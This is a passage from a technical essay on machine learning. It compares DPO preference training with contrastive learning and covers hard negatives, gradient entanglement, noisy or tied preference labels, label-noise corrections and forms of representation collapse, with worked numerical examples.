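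### The same formula with different scores

With only one negative, the InfoNCE loss simplifies to

loss = −ln σ( (s⁺ − s⁻) / τ )

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative. Replacing each similarity with a response's log-ratio, ln(p/q), and 1/τ with β gives the DPO loss. In the earlier example, the preferred response rose to 1.5 times its reference probability and the rejected one fell to half. With β at 0.1, the softmax over these two scores gives the preferred response a share of 0.5274, and −ln 0.5274 is 0.640, the same DPO loss as before.

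Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive the link between contrastive learning and DPO from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from an ideal model, which is the reference model reweighted by reward, and the others from the reference model itself. The player sees the responses and their rewards and guesses which one came from the ideal model. The correct probabilities are a softmax over the rewards. Training a language model's log-ratios to match them gives an InfoNCE-type loss for any number of responses. With two responses and the rewards scaled up until the better response gets all the probability, this loss becomes the DPO loss.

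The match is even closer for one-token responses. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. Both logits are inner products with the same hidden embedding, just as both similarities in InfoNCE are inner products with the same anchor. When a model learns to prefer "No" over "Never", the hidden embedding is the anchor, the unembedding of "No" is the positive, and the unembedding of "Never" is the negative.

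Two papers from 2025 start instead from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) consider the mutual information between a response and its label, preferred or rejected, given the prompt. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on this mutual information, and when the scoring function is β times the log-ratio, maximizing the bound is equivalent to minimizing the DPO loss. The derivation assumes that the negative is an ordinary sample from the reference model, but in a real preference pair it is the response that a rater judged worse.

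Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, use the mutual information between the model in training and an imaginary model that writes the preferred responses. They also arrive at DPO, but through a different bound and only after replacing the imaginary model with the reference model in the formula. They argue that their bound gives unstable gradients with only one negative, and support this with a simulation in which a small network estimates the mutual information of two correlated variables. This is weak evidence about DPO because the simulation involves no language model, and because DPO's weight on a pair can't exceed 1, which limits the exploding gradients that the bound can otherwise cause.

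Links of this kind may be too easy to find. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) criticizes a framework by Wu and colleagues that treats both DPO and GRPO as contrastive learning. It calls the framework "broadly permissive" because it covers any method that pushes a model's weights in opposite directions for good and bad outputs. The mutual-information papers are more specific, since they reproduce the DPO formula itself. But they derive it from two different quantities using two different bounds, and each then substitutes another bound to get a new loss. These derivations are therefore little evidence of how DPO behaves on similar pairs. Whether the findings about hard negatives apply to DPO depends on whether they rest on features that DPO shares.

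### What contrastive learning found about similar negatives

InfoNCE pushes all the negatives away from the anchor, but not equally. The share of the push that negative j receives is

exp(sⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the negatives. The pull on the positive is as strong as all these pushes together. A lower temperature concentrates the push on the nearest negatives, which spreads the embeddings more evenly but also separates items that belong together. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. They trained image networks at different temperatures, froze them, and tested how well a simple classifier could use the embeddings.

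| Temperature | Evenness of spread, CIFAR-100 | Mean similarity within a class, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.86 | 0.10 | 51.8% | 71.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.18 | 0.33 | 51.0% | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.96 | 0.34 | 48.3% | 63.6% |

At a temperature of 0.07, two images of the same class were hardly more similar than unrelated vectors, and accuracy suffered. At 1.0, images of the same class stayed closer together, but so did images of different classes. A loss that pushed all negatives away equally did worst, with 39.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The same loss reached 55.7% when it used only the 4,095 negatives nearest to the anchor. So the network needs hard negatives, but they can be supplied by selecting the nearest ones as well as by the weighting formula.

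Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, control the hardness directly. Instead of drawing negatives at random from the data, they draw them from

q(x⁻) ∝ exp( b · ⟨f(x), f(x⁻)⟩ ) · p(x⁻)

where f(x) is the anchor's embedding, f(x⁻) is the negative's, p(x⁻) is how common the negative is in the data, and b sets the hardness. (The paper writes β for b, but it has nothing to do with DPO's β.) With b at 1, the sampler draws a negative whose inner product with the anchor is 1.2 about 3.3 times as often as an equally common one whose inner product is 0. With b at 2, it draws it 11 times as often.

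The method also requires the negative to belong to a different class from the anchor. There are no labels, so it approximates this by estimating how much of the pool shares the anchor's class and subtracting that part. The program reweights the negatives already in the batch instead of drawing new samples, and this takes two extra lines of code.

On tinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, this raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.0%. The correction for shared classes alone gave 53.7%, so most of the gain came from using harder negatives. With 510 negatives per anchor, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 a small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. Training was also faster. On STL10, the network needed 60 passes over the data to match the accuracy that ordinary sampling reached in 400.

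Raising b further did not always improve accuracy. To find out why, Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose true positives, which let the method correct much more accurately for negatives from the anchor's own class. Accuracy then rose with b until it levelled off. In these experiments, very hard negatives therefore did harm mainly because many of them belonged to the anchor's class and so were not true negatives.

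Mislabelled negatives can't be the only danger in preference pairs, which do come with labels. If they were, a near-duplicate pair with a correct label should be especially useful. But in the Persona experiment, training on a clear preference for "No" over "Never" still made "Yes" more likely for a time.

Zhu and colleagues generated rejected answers from distorted images and found that moderate distortion worked best. The model scored 30.5 on the MM-Vet benchmark before training, 33.7 after training with rejected answers generated from mirrored images, 37.2 with weak noise and 34.6 with strong noise. Differences on the other two benchmarks were small. Mirroring an image often leaves the right answer unchanged, so its lower score could come from rejected answers that were no worse than the preferred ones, from near-duplicate text, or from both.

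### Triplets that move the wrong way

Metric learning trains on labeled triplets of an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from another class. Even with labels, the hardest negatives often made training fail, so researchers commonly avoided them. *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019) describes semi-hard mining, which picks negatives that are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still close enough to produce a loss. Earlier researchers had found that these negatives gave better networks than either random negatives or the hardest ones.

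*Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) explains why the hardest negatives fail. It analyses InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1, which gives the loss the same form as DPO's. In each step, the anchor moves toward the positive and away from the negative, the positive moves toward the anchor, and the negative moves away from the anchor. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of training on one-token responses, the hidden embedding and the two unembeddings move in these same directions.

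One problem comes from rescaling every embedding to length 1, which makes very similar items hard to separate. If two embeddings already point in nearly the same direction, pushing one directly away from the other mostly changes its length, and rescaling removes that change.

The other problem is that the network can't move one embedding at a time. A change to its parameters that pulls the anchor toward the positive is likely to drag along a negative that lies close to the anchor. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement, the word that Yuan and colleagues used four years later for the coupling of gradients in preference training. They model it by adding part of each intended change to the other:

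total change in s⁺ = Δ⁺ + k · Δ⁻

total change in s⁻ = Δ⁻ + k · Δ⁺

Here Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes that would occur if each embedding could move freely, and k is s⁺s⁻ times a constant for the strength of the coupling. The table applies this to two invented triplets, with the constant set to 1 and changes in units of a small step. It assumes the positive and the negative lie in perpendicular directions from the anchor.

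| Triplet | s⁺ | s⁻ | Intended change in s⁺ | Intended change in s⁻ | Total change in s⁺ | Total change in s⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative closer | 0.70 | 0.95 | +1.02 | −0.20 | +0.89 | +0.48 |
| Positive closer | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.20 | −1.02 | −0.48 | −0.89 |

In the first row, the negative should move away from the anchor but moves closer. The gap between s⁺ and s⁻ still improves by 0.41, so the loss falls. If this continues, all three embeddings end up at the same point. The loss falls from 0.826 to 0.693, but the network can no longer tell the images apart. On photographs of birds, cars and hotel rooms, where many triplets started with the negative closer, training on the hardest negatives ended in this kind of collapse.

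The second row looks like likelihood displacement. Both similarities fall, but the negative's falls further, so the loss improves. Xuan and colleagues consider this case less serious because the positive's similarity stops falling while it is still higher than the negative's. As the positive moves away from the anchor, rescaling removes less of the pull on it. In the example, s⁺ would stop falling at about 0.84 if s⁻ stayed at 0.70.

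DPO has only a weak version of this brake. A token's gradient grows as the token becomes less likely, which strengthens the upward push on a preferred response that is losing probability. But the rejected response's gradient grows in the same way, and its log-probability can fall without limit. The failure that is milder in metric learning can therefore be more serious in preference training.

This account is probably the closest precedent for gradient entanglement. In both, two items share parameters, the gap between them grows regardless of which way each one moves, and the item with the stronger push moves the other in the same direction. In triplets, the stronger push is often on the positive, because rescaling weakens the push on a very close negative, while in preference pairs it is often on the rejected response, which has the larger gradient. The main difference is that Yuan and colleagues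 derive the coupling from the gradients, whereas Xuan and colleagues assume a formula for it and check it against how real triplets move during training. Most of the hard triplets moved as predicted.

Their remedy was to ignore the positive and only push the negative away whenever the negative is closer to the anchor. On Hotels-50K, a set of hotel photographs, the nearest match came from the right hotel 29.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for semi-hard mining. The gain was 5.5 points on cars and 1 point or less on birds, clothes and other products. Hard triplets also remained most common late in training on the hotel photographs, where the gain was largest.

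Copying this remedy directly would make displacement worse. In the earlier near-duplicate example, with gradients of (2, 0) and (2.1, 0.1), an ordinary DPO step lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 0.2. Pushing only the rejected response down would lower the preferred response's log-probability by 4.2. Pushing only the preferred response up would raise its log-probability by 4 but raise the rejected response's by 4.2, so for a pair this similar, neither half of the update alone can raise the preferred response while lowering the rejected one.

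### Where preference pairs differ

A hard negative is close to the anchor, whereas a near-duplicate is close to the positive. In DPO, the anchor is the prompt and both responses are model outputs, so a hard negative in the contrastive sense is a rejected response to which the model assigns high probability given the prompt. *ReNCE* uses the term this way for wrong answers sampled from the model itself. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) defines hard negatives as responses with a high estimated reward. Neither definition requires the rejected response to resemble the preferred one.

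A negative can be close to the anchor without being close to the positive, unless both are extremely close to the anchor. If the positive and the negative both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.62. If both are at 0.99, it must be at least 0.96. Two responses in a preference dataset can both be likely yet very different, or both unlikely yet nearly identical. Advice to use harder negatives therefore doesn't necessarily mean using near-duplicates.

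DPO also lacks the weighting that makes InfoNCE concentrate on hard negatives. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) separates each negative's share of the push from the overall size of the update. With only one negative, as in DPO, that share is always 100%, so only the overall size can vary. That size is proportional to σ( (s⁻ − s⁺) / τ ), which is DPO's weight on a pair in different notation.

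In contrastive learning, a negative's gradient weight depends on its similarity to the anchor from the first step. With a temperature of 0.1 and a positive whose similarity is 0.8, the weight is 0.12 for a negative with similarity 0.6 and 0.0003 for one with similarity 0. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the model and the reference model are identical and every log-ratio is 0. At that point, the weight doesn't yet depend on how similar the two responses are or how likely the model finds them.

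Zhang and Stratos noticed the same thing in their own method, which compares the model with its previous version, and considered it a weakness. They fix it by adding a reward-based bonus to the scores of wrong answers. In their settings, a wrong answer in the right format initially receives about 5% less push than one that also gets the format wrong, which slightly favors easy negatives over hard ones.

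Because all pairs start with equal weight, DPO doesn't ignore easy negatives either. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −300. A contrastive loss on the log-probabilities themselves would produce almost no gradient from this pair. DPO measures both responses against the reference model, so the gap of 200 doesn't affect the pair's starting weight, and DPO initially pushes the rejected response down as hard as any other. According to the squeezing account, pushing down an output that is already very unlikely does the most damage.

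Near-duplicate pairs come to dominate as training continues, because their margins grow slowly and their weights stay close to 0.5 while those of distinct pairs shrink. This resembles InfoNCE's emphasis on hard negatives, but the weights depend on how much the model has separated the two responses since training began, not on their current similarity.

This emphasis should be strongest over several passes through the data. In a single pass, the model sees each pair once, so only updates on other pairs can change a pair's weight before the model trains on it. Those updates barely change a near-duplicate's margin, because g⁺ − g⁻ is short. A near-duplicate that comes up late in the pass will therefore still have a weight of about 0.5, while many pairs with distinct responses will have lower weights by then.

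These differences affect how strongly DPO trains on a pair, but the two responses remain coupled. As with triplets, the probabilities of similar responses should therefore move together, and the direction can flip when one of the two pushes becomes slightly stronger. The experiments on gradient entanglement show much the same pattern.

The parallel does not extend to the rest of the outputs. An anchor can become less similar to both the positive and the negative without becoming more similar to any other image, because similarities have no fixed sum. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the average of p/q over all responses, weighted by q, is always 1. In the earlier example where both probabilities were half their intended values, the ratios were 0.75 and 0.25, so the average ratio for the other responses had to rise to 1.18.

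A third image can still move closer to the anchor by accident. When the anchor moves, the image's similarity to it changes in proportion to the image's inner product with the difference between the positive and the negative, before rescaling. Razin and colleagues have the same term for a third token, and it favours "Yes" when a model learns to prefer "No" over "Never". Researchers in contrastive learning had less reason to worry about this because, with thousands of negatives per anchor, an image that has wrongly moved closer will probably soon appear as a negative. Because it is close, it will then receive a large share of the gradient that pushes negatives away from the anchor.

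A preference pair has no such correction. In most pairs of the refusal experiment, both responses are refusals. If training on such a pair makes compliance more likely, nothing in the pair can lower its probability again.

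## Rejected responses that are not worse

In most pairs in the refusal experiment, the responses were too similar, and the rejected one also wasn't clearly worse than the preferred one. Both responses refused, and the preference label came from a reward model. Contrastive learning has a related problem, called sampling bias, and a correction for it. That correction might be worth adapting if bad labels, rather than similar text, did the damage.

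### Similar text and bad labels

A pair can have either fault without the other. In this table, similarity means similarity of wording.

| | Label is right | Label is wrong or arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | A solution ending "so x = 4" over the same solution ending "so x = −4" | Two refusals to write the pyramid-scheme email, ranked by a reward model |
| Different wording | A refusal over a compliant answer to the same unsafe request | A 356-word and a 53-word answer on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, ranked by one rater |

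The necklace pair comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who studied pairs on which human raters disagreed.

People often confuse the two faults. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 developers discarded "samples with similar responses", by which the developers seem to have meant responses with similar ratings. The term "noisy pairs" in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* also blurs the distinction, because it suggests bad labels but refers to likelihoods.

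The comparisons that Razin and colleagues made varied both faults together. Refusal rates collapsed when most pairs had both faults, but not when every pair contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer and so had neither. Filtering by CHES score also tended to remove both faults at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which fault mattered.

In the sentiment test by Yuan and colleagues, the labels were correct and the responses differed by one word, but the preferred response lost probability when shared words followed the differing word. Similarity alone can therefore cause displacement, though the test didn't look for harmful outputs.

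Arbitrary labels alone do not lower the preferred response's log-probability on average, at least on the first step. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two responses, with gradients a and b, is preferred. The preferred response's log-probability changes by C · (‖a‖² − ⟨a, b⟩) under one label and by C · (‖b‖² − ⟨a, b⟩) under the other. The average is C · ‖a − b‖² / 2, which is never negative. With the near-duplicate gradients used earlier, (2, 0) and (2.1, 0.1), the preferred response loses 0.2 under one label and gains 0.22 under the other. The two possible updates are also exact opposites, so on average they push neither toward compliance nor away from it.

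Yet Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random. Unless chance in the random labels or the minority of pairs with meaningful labels produced these results, the cause must be something that the first-step formula leaves out. One possible cause is that a model's own samples are on average more likely under that model than under any other, so almost any large change to the model tends to make them less likely. This could explain part of the fall in the preferred responses' probability, but not the shift to compliance.

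### An experiment that could separate them

A cleaner test would train only on pairs of refusals, so that no pair contains a compliant answer. Researchers would build four training sets, one for each cell of the table:

- For right labels, they would plant an error in the rejected refusal, such as a claim that pyramid schemes are legal.
- For arbitrary labels, they would take two sound refusals and flip a coin.
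- For similar pairs, the two refusals would differ by a few words, and for different pairs they would share almost none.

The four sets would need the same number of pairs and the same response lengths, and each training run would need the same learning rate. The coin-flip sets would also need several draws of labels, because one draw could push the model in some direction by chance. Researchers would then measure the log-probability of the preferred responses and the refusal rate on new prompts.

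If refusals dropped with both similar sets, the cause would be similarity, and if they dropped with both coin-flip sets, the cause would be the labels. If they dropped only with the set that has both faults, neither fault would do much harm by itself. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

### Sampling bias and the debiased contrastive loss

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning* that contrastive learning usually lacks explicit negative signals, so programs pick negatives from the rest of the data. If one photograph in ten shows a dog, about one in ten random negatives for a dog photograph will also show a dog. These are false negatives, and training pushes their representations away from that of the original photograph.

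Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, call this sampling bias. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they showed that networks did better when class labels kept false negatives out. Their corrected loss gets part of this benefit without labels.

The derivation starts by writing the pool of candidate negatives as a mixture. Let c be the class prior, the chance that a random item shares the anchor's class. Then

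pool(x) = c · same(x) + (1 − c) · different(x)

where same(x) and different(x) are the distributions of items inside and outside the anchor's class. Solving for the true negatives gives

different(x) = ( pool(x) − c · same(x) ) / (1 − c)

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, but the loss only needs the average of exp(s/τ) over it, where s is an item's similarity to the anchor and τ is the temperature. Averages mix in the same proportions, so

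A_different = ( A_pool − c · A_same ) / (1 − c)

The negatives in the batch give an estimate of A_pool, and the positive gives an estimate of A_same. With N negatives, the debiased loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + N · A_different ) ]

The subtraction can produce an impossibly small or negative estimate, so the program keeps A_different at or above exp(−1/τ), the value for items that point directly away from the anchor.

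Suppose a dog photograph has a positive with similarity 0.8 and ten negatives: another dog at 0.6 and nine other objects at 0. With τ at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the exponentials are 4.95 for the positive, 3.32 for the other dog and 1 for each object. The average over the ten negatives is 1.23, so A_different is (1.23 − 0.50) / 0.9, or 0.82, while the true value is 1. The estimate is too low because the positive, an altered copy of the same photograph, is closer to the anchor than the other dog is. With this correction, the loss falls from 1.25 to 0.98, whereas ten true negatives would give 1.10.

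The correction doesn't identify which negative is the other dog, so that dog still receives 27% of the total push. With a single positive, both the ordinary and the debiased loss depend only on the ratio between the summed terms for the negatives and the term for the positive. Unless the lower limit applies, the correction therefore makes this anchor's update 1.46 times as large but leaves its direction unchanged. This changes how much each anchor counts relative to the others. Using several positives to estimate A_same does change the direction, because the loss then pulls all of them toward the anchor.

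The gains were uneven. On STL10, another set of photographs, accuracy rose by 4.26 points with a single positive, and extra positives raised it further. On ImageNet-100, where false negatives are rarer because there are a hundred classes, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. Sentence embeddings improved on four of six tasks. The derivation also assumes that all classes are equally common. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) replaces the constant prior with one that varies by sample.

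### The nearest match in preference data

DPO has no pool to correct, because each pair has only one rejected response, which somebody has labelled as worse, rightly or wrongly. DPO comes closest to having a contrastive pool when developers choose rejected responses without judging them. In OLMo 3, for example, many rejected responses come from a much smaller model, and some are presumably as good as the larger model's answers.

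*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons why methods from negative sampling don't transfer directly. Alignment trains a model to generate text rather than to classify it, and good responses are scarcer and harder to recognize than bad ones. In the Anthropic dialogues, the paper found that preferred responses were only marginally less harmful than rejected ones, and that some preferred responses were toxic. The debiased loss would help little there, because it relies on the preferred response being good.

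A correction for unreliable labels is a better match. *I-Con* (2025), a framework that unifies many representation learning methods, puts the uncertainty about false negatives into the network's target, whereas Chuang and colleagues alter the softmax. The equivalent for a preference pair is label smoothing, which treats the preferred response as better with, say, 90% confidence rather than 100%.

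Write m for the margin relative to the reference model multiplied by β, ℓ(m) = −ln σ(m) for the DPO loss, and ε for the chance that a label is flipped. The smoothed loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased: its average over random flips isn't the loss one would get from clean labels. They propose

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

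Flipping a label swaps ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m). Averaging over flips cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves ℓ(m) with a coefficient of (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers the clean loss.

The two corrections move a pair's weight in opposite directions. The table gives the weights at the start of training, when m is 0. The last column gives roughly how much data the robust loss needs, compared with DPO on clean labels.

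| Flip rate ε | DPO | Smoothed loss | Robust loss | Data needed by robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 1.6 times |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | no amount is enough |

The robust loss is undefined at ε = 0.5 because it divides by zero. No other formula could fix this, because labels assigned by coin flip contain no information about which response is better. Two equally good refusals ranked at random are an example.

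At lower flip rates, the robust loss can work well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the robust loss, matching DPO on clean labels. The test favored the robust loss because the flips were random and the researchers knew their rate. Smoothing also did poorly in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026). Across three models and seven sets of prompts, with no added noise, the smoothed model lost to plain DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons.

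### Why a corrected label doesn't stop displacement

Both corrected losses depend on the two responses only through their margin, so they can rescale or reverse one pair's update, g⁺ − g⁻, but can't otherwise change its direction. In the near-duplicate example above, with ε at 0.1, smoothing reduces the preferred response's first-step fall from 0.2 to 0.16, and the robust loss increases it to 0.25. In every case, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 for each unit the margin grows.

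Reversing the label doesn't separate the two responses either, since both then gain probability. A correct label determines which response training should favor, but their similarity still makes their probabilities rise or fall together.

Corrections change how much each pair counts, so they can change the total update from many pairs. That is presumably how the robust loss helped with the film reviews. It could reduce displacement indirectly if it gave less weight to the pairs responsible, but a single flip rate for the whole dataset doesn't identify those pairs. A pair's weight under the robust loss also never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), so training continues to update on pairs whose weight under DPO would eventually approach zero.

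### How often raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with several human ratings per pair. Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers sorted the causes by hand and found that most disagreements came from things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt rather than from mistakes. This is a problem for the corrections above, which assume that each pair has a right answer and that labels depart from it at random.

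In MultiPref, differences between two kinds of refusal contributed to 20% of the cases where annotators' preferences diverged. For example, when a prompt asked why Latinos are privileged, one response said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologized and rejected the premise.

Which response is rejected can also depend on who rates the pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers' and screened experts' ratings of the same MultiPref pairs. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Even on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

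Automatic raters' scores often don't reflect this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter reward model and found that it gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.84 when people agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most people called the pair a tie. A reward model that breaks ties between refusals can therefore give one of them a high win probability with little basis for preferring it.

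Labels are often less reliable when responses are close in quality. *ReFigBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, compared an AI judge with people. The judge agreed with people about half the time when its two scores were within two points of each other, and 87% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied people's choices between two models' answers and also found that ties were concentrated where the models were closely matched.

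Jha found no such pattern. Experts and crowdworkers chose different majority labels on 48% to 51% of pairs, whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. This doesn't directly contradict the *ReFigBench* result, because the models' average quality may be a poor guide to the quality of two particular responses. None of these studies measured how similar the texts were, so we don't know how often near-duplicate pairs have unreliable labels.

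### Training on ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to leave them out. To test the effect of keeping them, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse in nearly every comparison, though it kept the model closer to the reference model.

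They then switched to preference models from 1967 and 1970 that allow a third outcome, a tie, which is most likely when the margin is zero. Training on a tied pair now shrinks the margin instead of widening it, and the tied pairs no longer hurt performance.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a tie as the same pair labelled both ways. The average of the two losses is the smoothed loss with ε at 0.5, so smoothing still makes sense at the value of ε where the robust loss fails. The pair's weight is then σ(m) − 0.5, and it pushes toward a smaller margin. The weight is 0 at the start of training and 0.23 when m reaches 1, so a tie has an effect only after other training has separated its two responses.

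These ties are meant to stop a model from learning superficial preferences, such as one for longer answers. A program rewrites the preferred response in a different style without changing its content, so the two responses are equally good but not identical. Moya and colleagues found that ties with the largest margins, in either direction, were especially useful, so training needed fewer ties than when they were selected at random.

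In the refusal experiment, labelling each pair of refusals both ways would exactly cancel the pair's first update, whereas choosing one label by coin flip leaves a full-sized update. Labelling both ways would be a useful fifth condition for the experiment proposed earlier. But a tie loss controls only the margin. If two refusals have already lost the same amount of log-probability, their margin is still zero, so the loss does not restore the lost probability.

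Cho and colleagues try to recognize ties and wrong labels during training. Their method compares each pair's margin with a running average. It treats a margin well above the average as evidence that the label is right, one well below it as evidence that the label is flipped, and one near it as evidence of a tie. When they flipped 30% of the labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way still beat one trained with DPO on clean labels in 61.9% of comparisons on one set of prompts. The next best method won 56.9%.

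When they instead replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, their method won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO on the same data. On ordinary data, though, most of the benefit came from handling flipped labels. Removing that part of the method lowered performance by 7.4 points on average, while removing the part that handles ties lowered it by 1.4.

Near-duplicates could cause errors in a method like this. A pair's margin may stay small because the preference is unclear, or because the two texts are so alike that training can hardly separate them. The pair ending in "so x = 4" and "so x = −4" could look like a tie for the second reason, even though its label is indisputable.

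## Representation collapse and concentrated outputs

If training concentrated a model's hidden embeddings in a few directions, most responses would have similar embeddings, and lowering the probability of one would tend to lower the probability of others. Researchers in contrastive learning call this collapse, and it might explain likelihood displacement. But the term has at least four meanings, and evidence for collapse in one sense is often not evidence for it in another.

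### Four kinds of collapse

| Kind | What happens | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total collapse | Every item gets the same embedding | Contrastive training without effective negatives |
| Dimensional collapse | Embeddings vary in only some of the available directions | Contrastive training, even with negatives |
| Neural collapse | Items of one class share an embedding, and the classes are evenly spaced | Classifiers trained long after they stop making errors |
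| Output concentration | A few responses take most of the probability | Language models after fine-tuning |

Total collapse makes embeddings useless, but neural collapse can be a good sign. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described it in classifiers that were trained beyond the point where they fitted every training example. The embeddings in each class converge on their class average. These averages end up equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to each other, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) explains that this can help with new items, because an embedding near its class average will probably get the right label.

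Language models may not have the same ideal geometry, since many different tokens can follow the same text. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) finds that giving all texts with the same next token one shared embedding does not minimize the usual training loss.

### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of embeddings really uses. One subtracts the average embedding, finds the perpendicular directions along which the rest varies, and works out each direction's share of the total variance. With pᵢ for the share of direction i,

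effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

For embeddings with four dimensions, it runs from 1 to 4:

| Shares of variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 |

A low effective rank isn't always a fault. After neural collapse, the embeddings of a ten-class classifier have an effective rank of at most 9, regardless of their dimension.

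Embeddings can also be crowded together and still have full effective rank. For example, the two-dimensional embeddings (6, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1) all point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.92. But subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves equal variance in both dimensions, so the effective rank is 2, the maximum.

### How contrastive learning loses dimensions

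A network trained only to bring an anchor and its positive together could succeed by giving every image the same embedding. Negatives make that a poor solution. If all embeddings are equal, InfoNCE with two negatives gives a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, compared with 0.63 in the earlier dog example at a temperature of 0.5. Even with negatives, the hardest triplets in the experiments by Xuan and colleagues led to total collapse.

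Negatives also don't guarantee that a network will use all its dimensions. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained a network on ImageNet with the method of altered photographs described earlier. The variance of its 128-dimensional embeddings fell to nearly zero in some directions.

They found two causes in simplified networks. The first is strong alteration of the images. In a network with one linear layer, the weight matrix W changes at the rate

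dW/dt = W · (D − A)

where D measures how much different images vary and A how much two altered copies of the same image vary, both weighted by the loss. If the copies vary more than the images in some direction, the network's response to that direction shrinks. With a difference of −0.5 that stays fixed, less than 1% of the original response remains by time 10. For instance, a program that distorts colours more than real photographs differ in colour could teach the network to ignore colour.

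The second cause requires at least two layers. Each direction has a strength in each layer, and its strength in the first layer grows at a rate proportional to that strength times the square of its strength in the second. If both strengths are 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the first-layer strength of the stronger direction grows 125 times as fast, other things being equal. Weak directions therefore stay near zero while strong ones grow.

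Neither cause applies directly to DPO. The first is absent because the DPO loss doesn't pull two versions of the same item together. The second could in principle affect any deep network, but these networks start from random weights, whereas preference training makes small changes to a model whose representations already use many directions.

Hard negatives also seem to prevent dimensional collapse. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* that the best possible embeddings for contrastive learning with class labels show neural collapse. In their experiments, ordinary training from random weights ended in dimensional collapse instead. Training could reach neural collapse when the negatives were suitably hard and the embeddings were rescaled to a limited length. A suitable starting point also avoided dimensional collapse without hard negatives,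 so the outcome depends on more than the loss. If rejected responses acted like these negatives, pairs of similar responses should spread embeddings out.

### A tool borrowed from neural-collapse research

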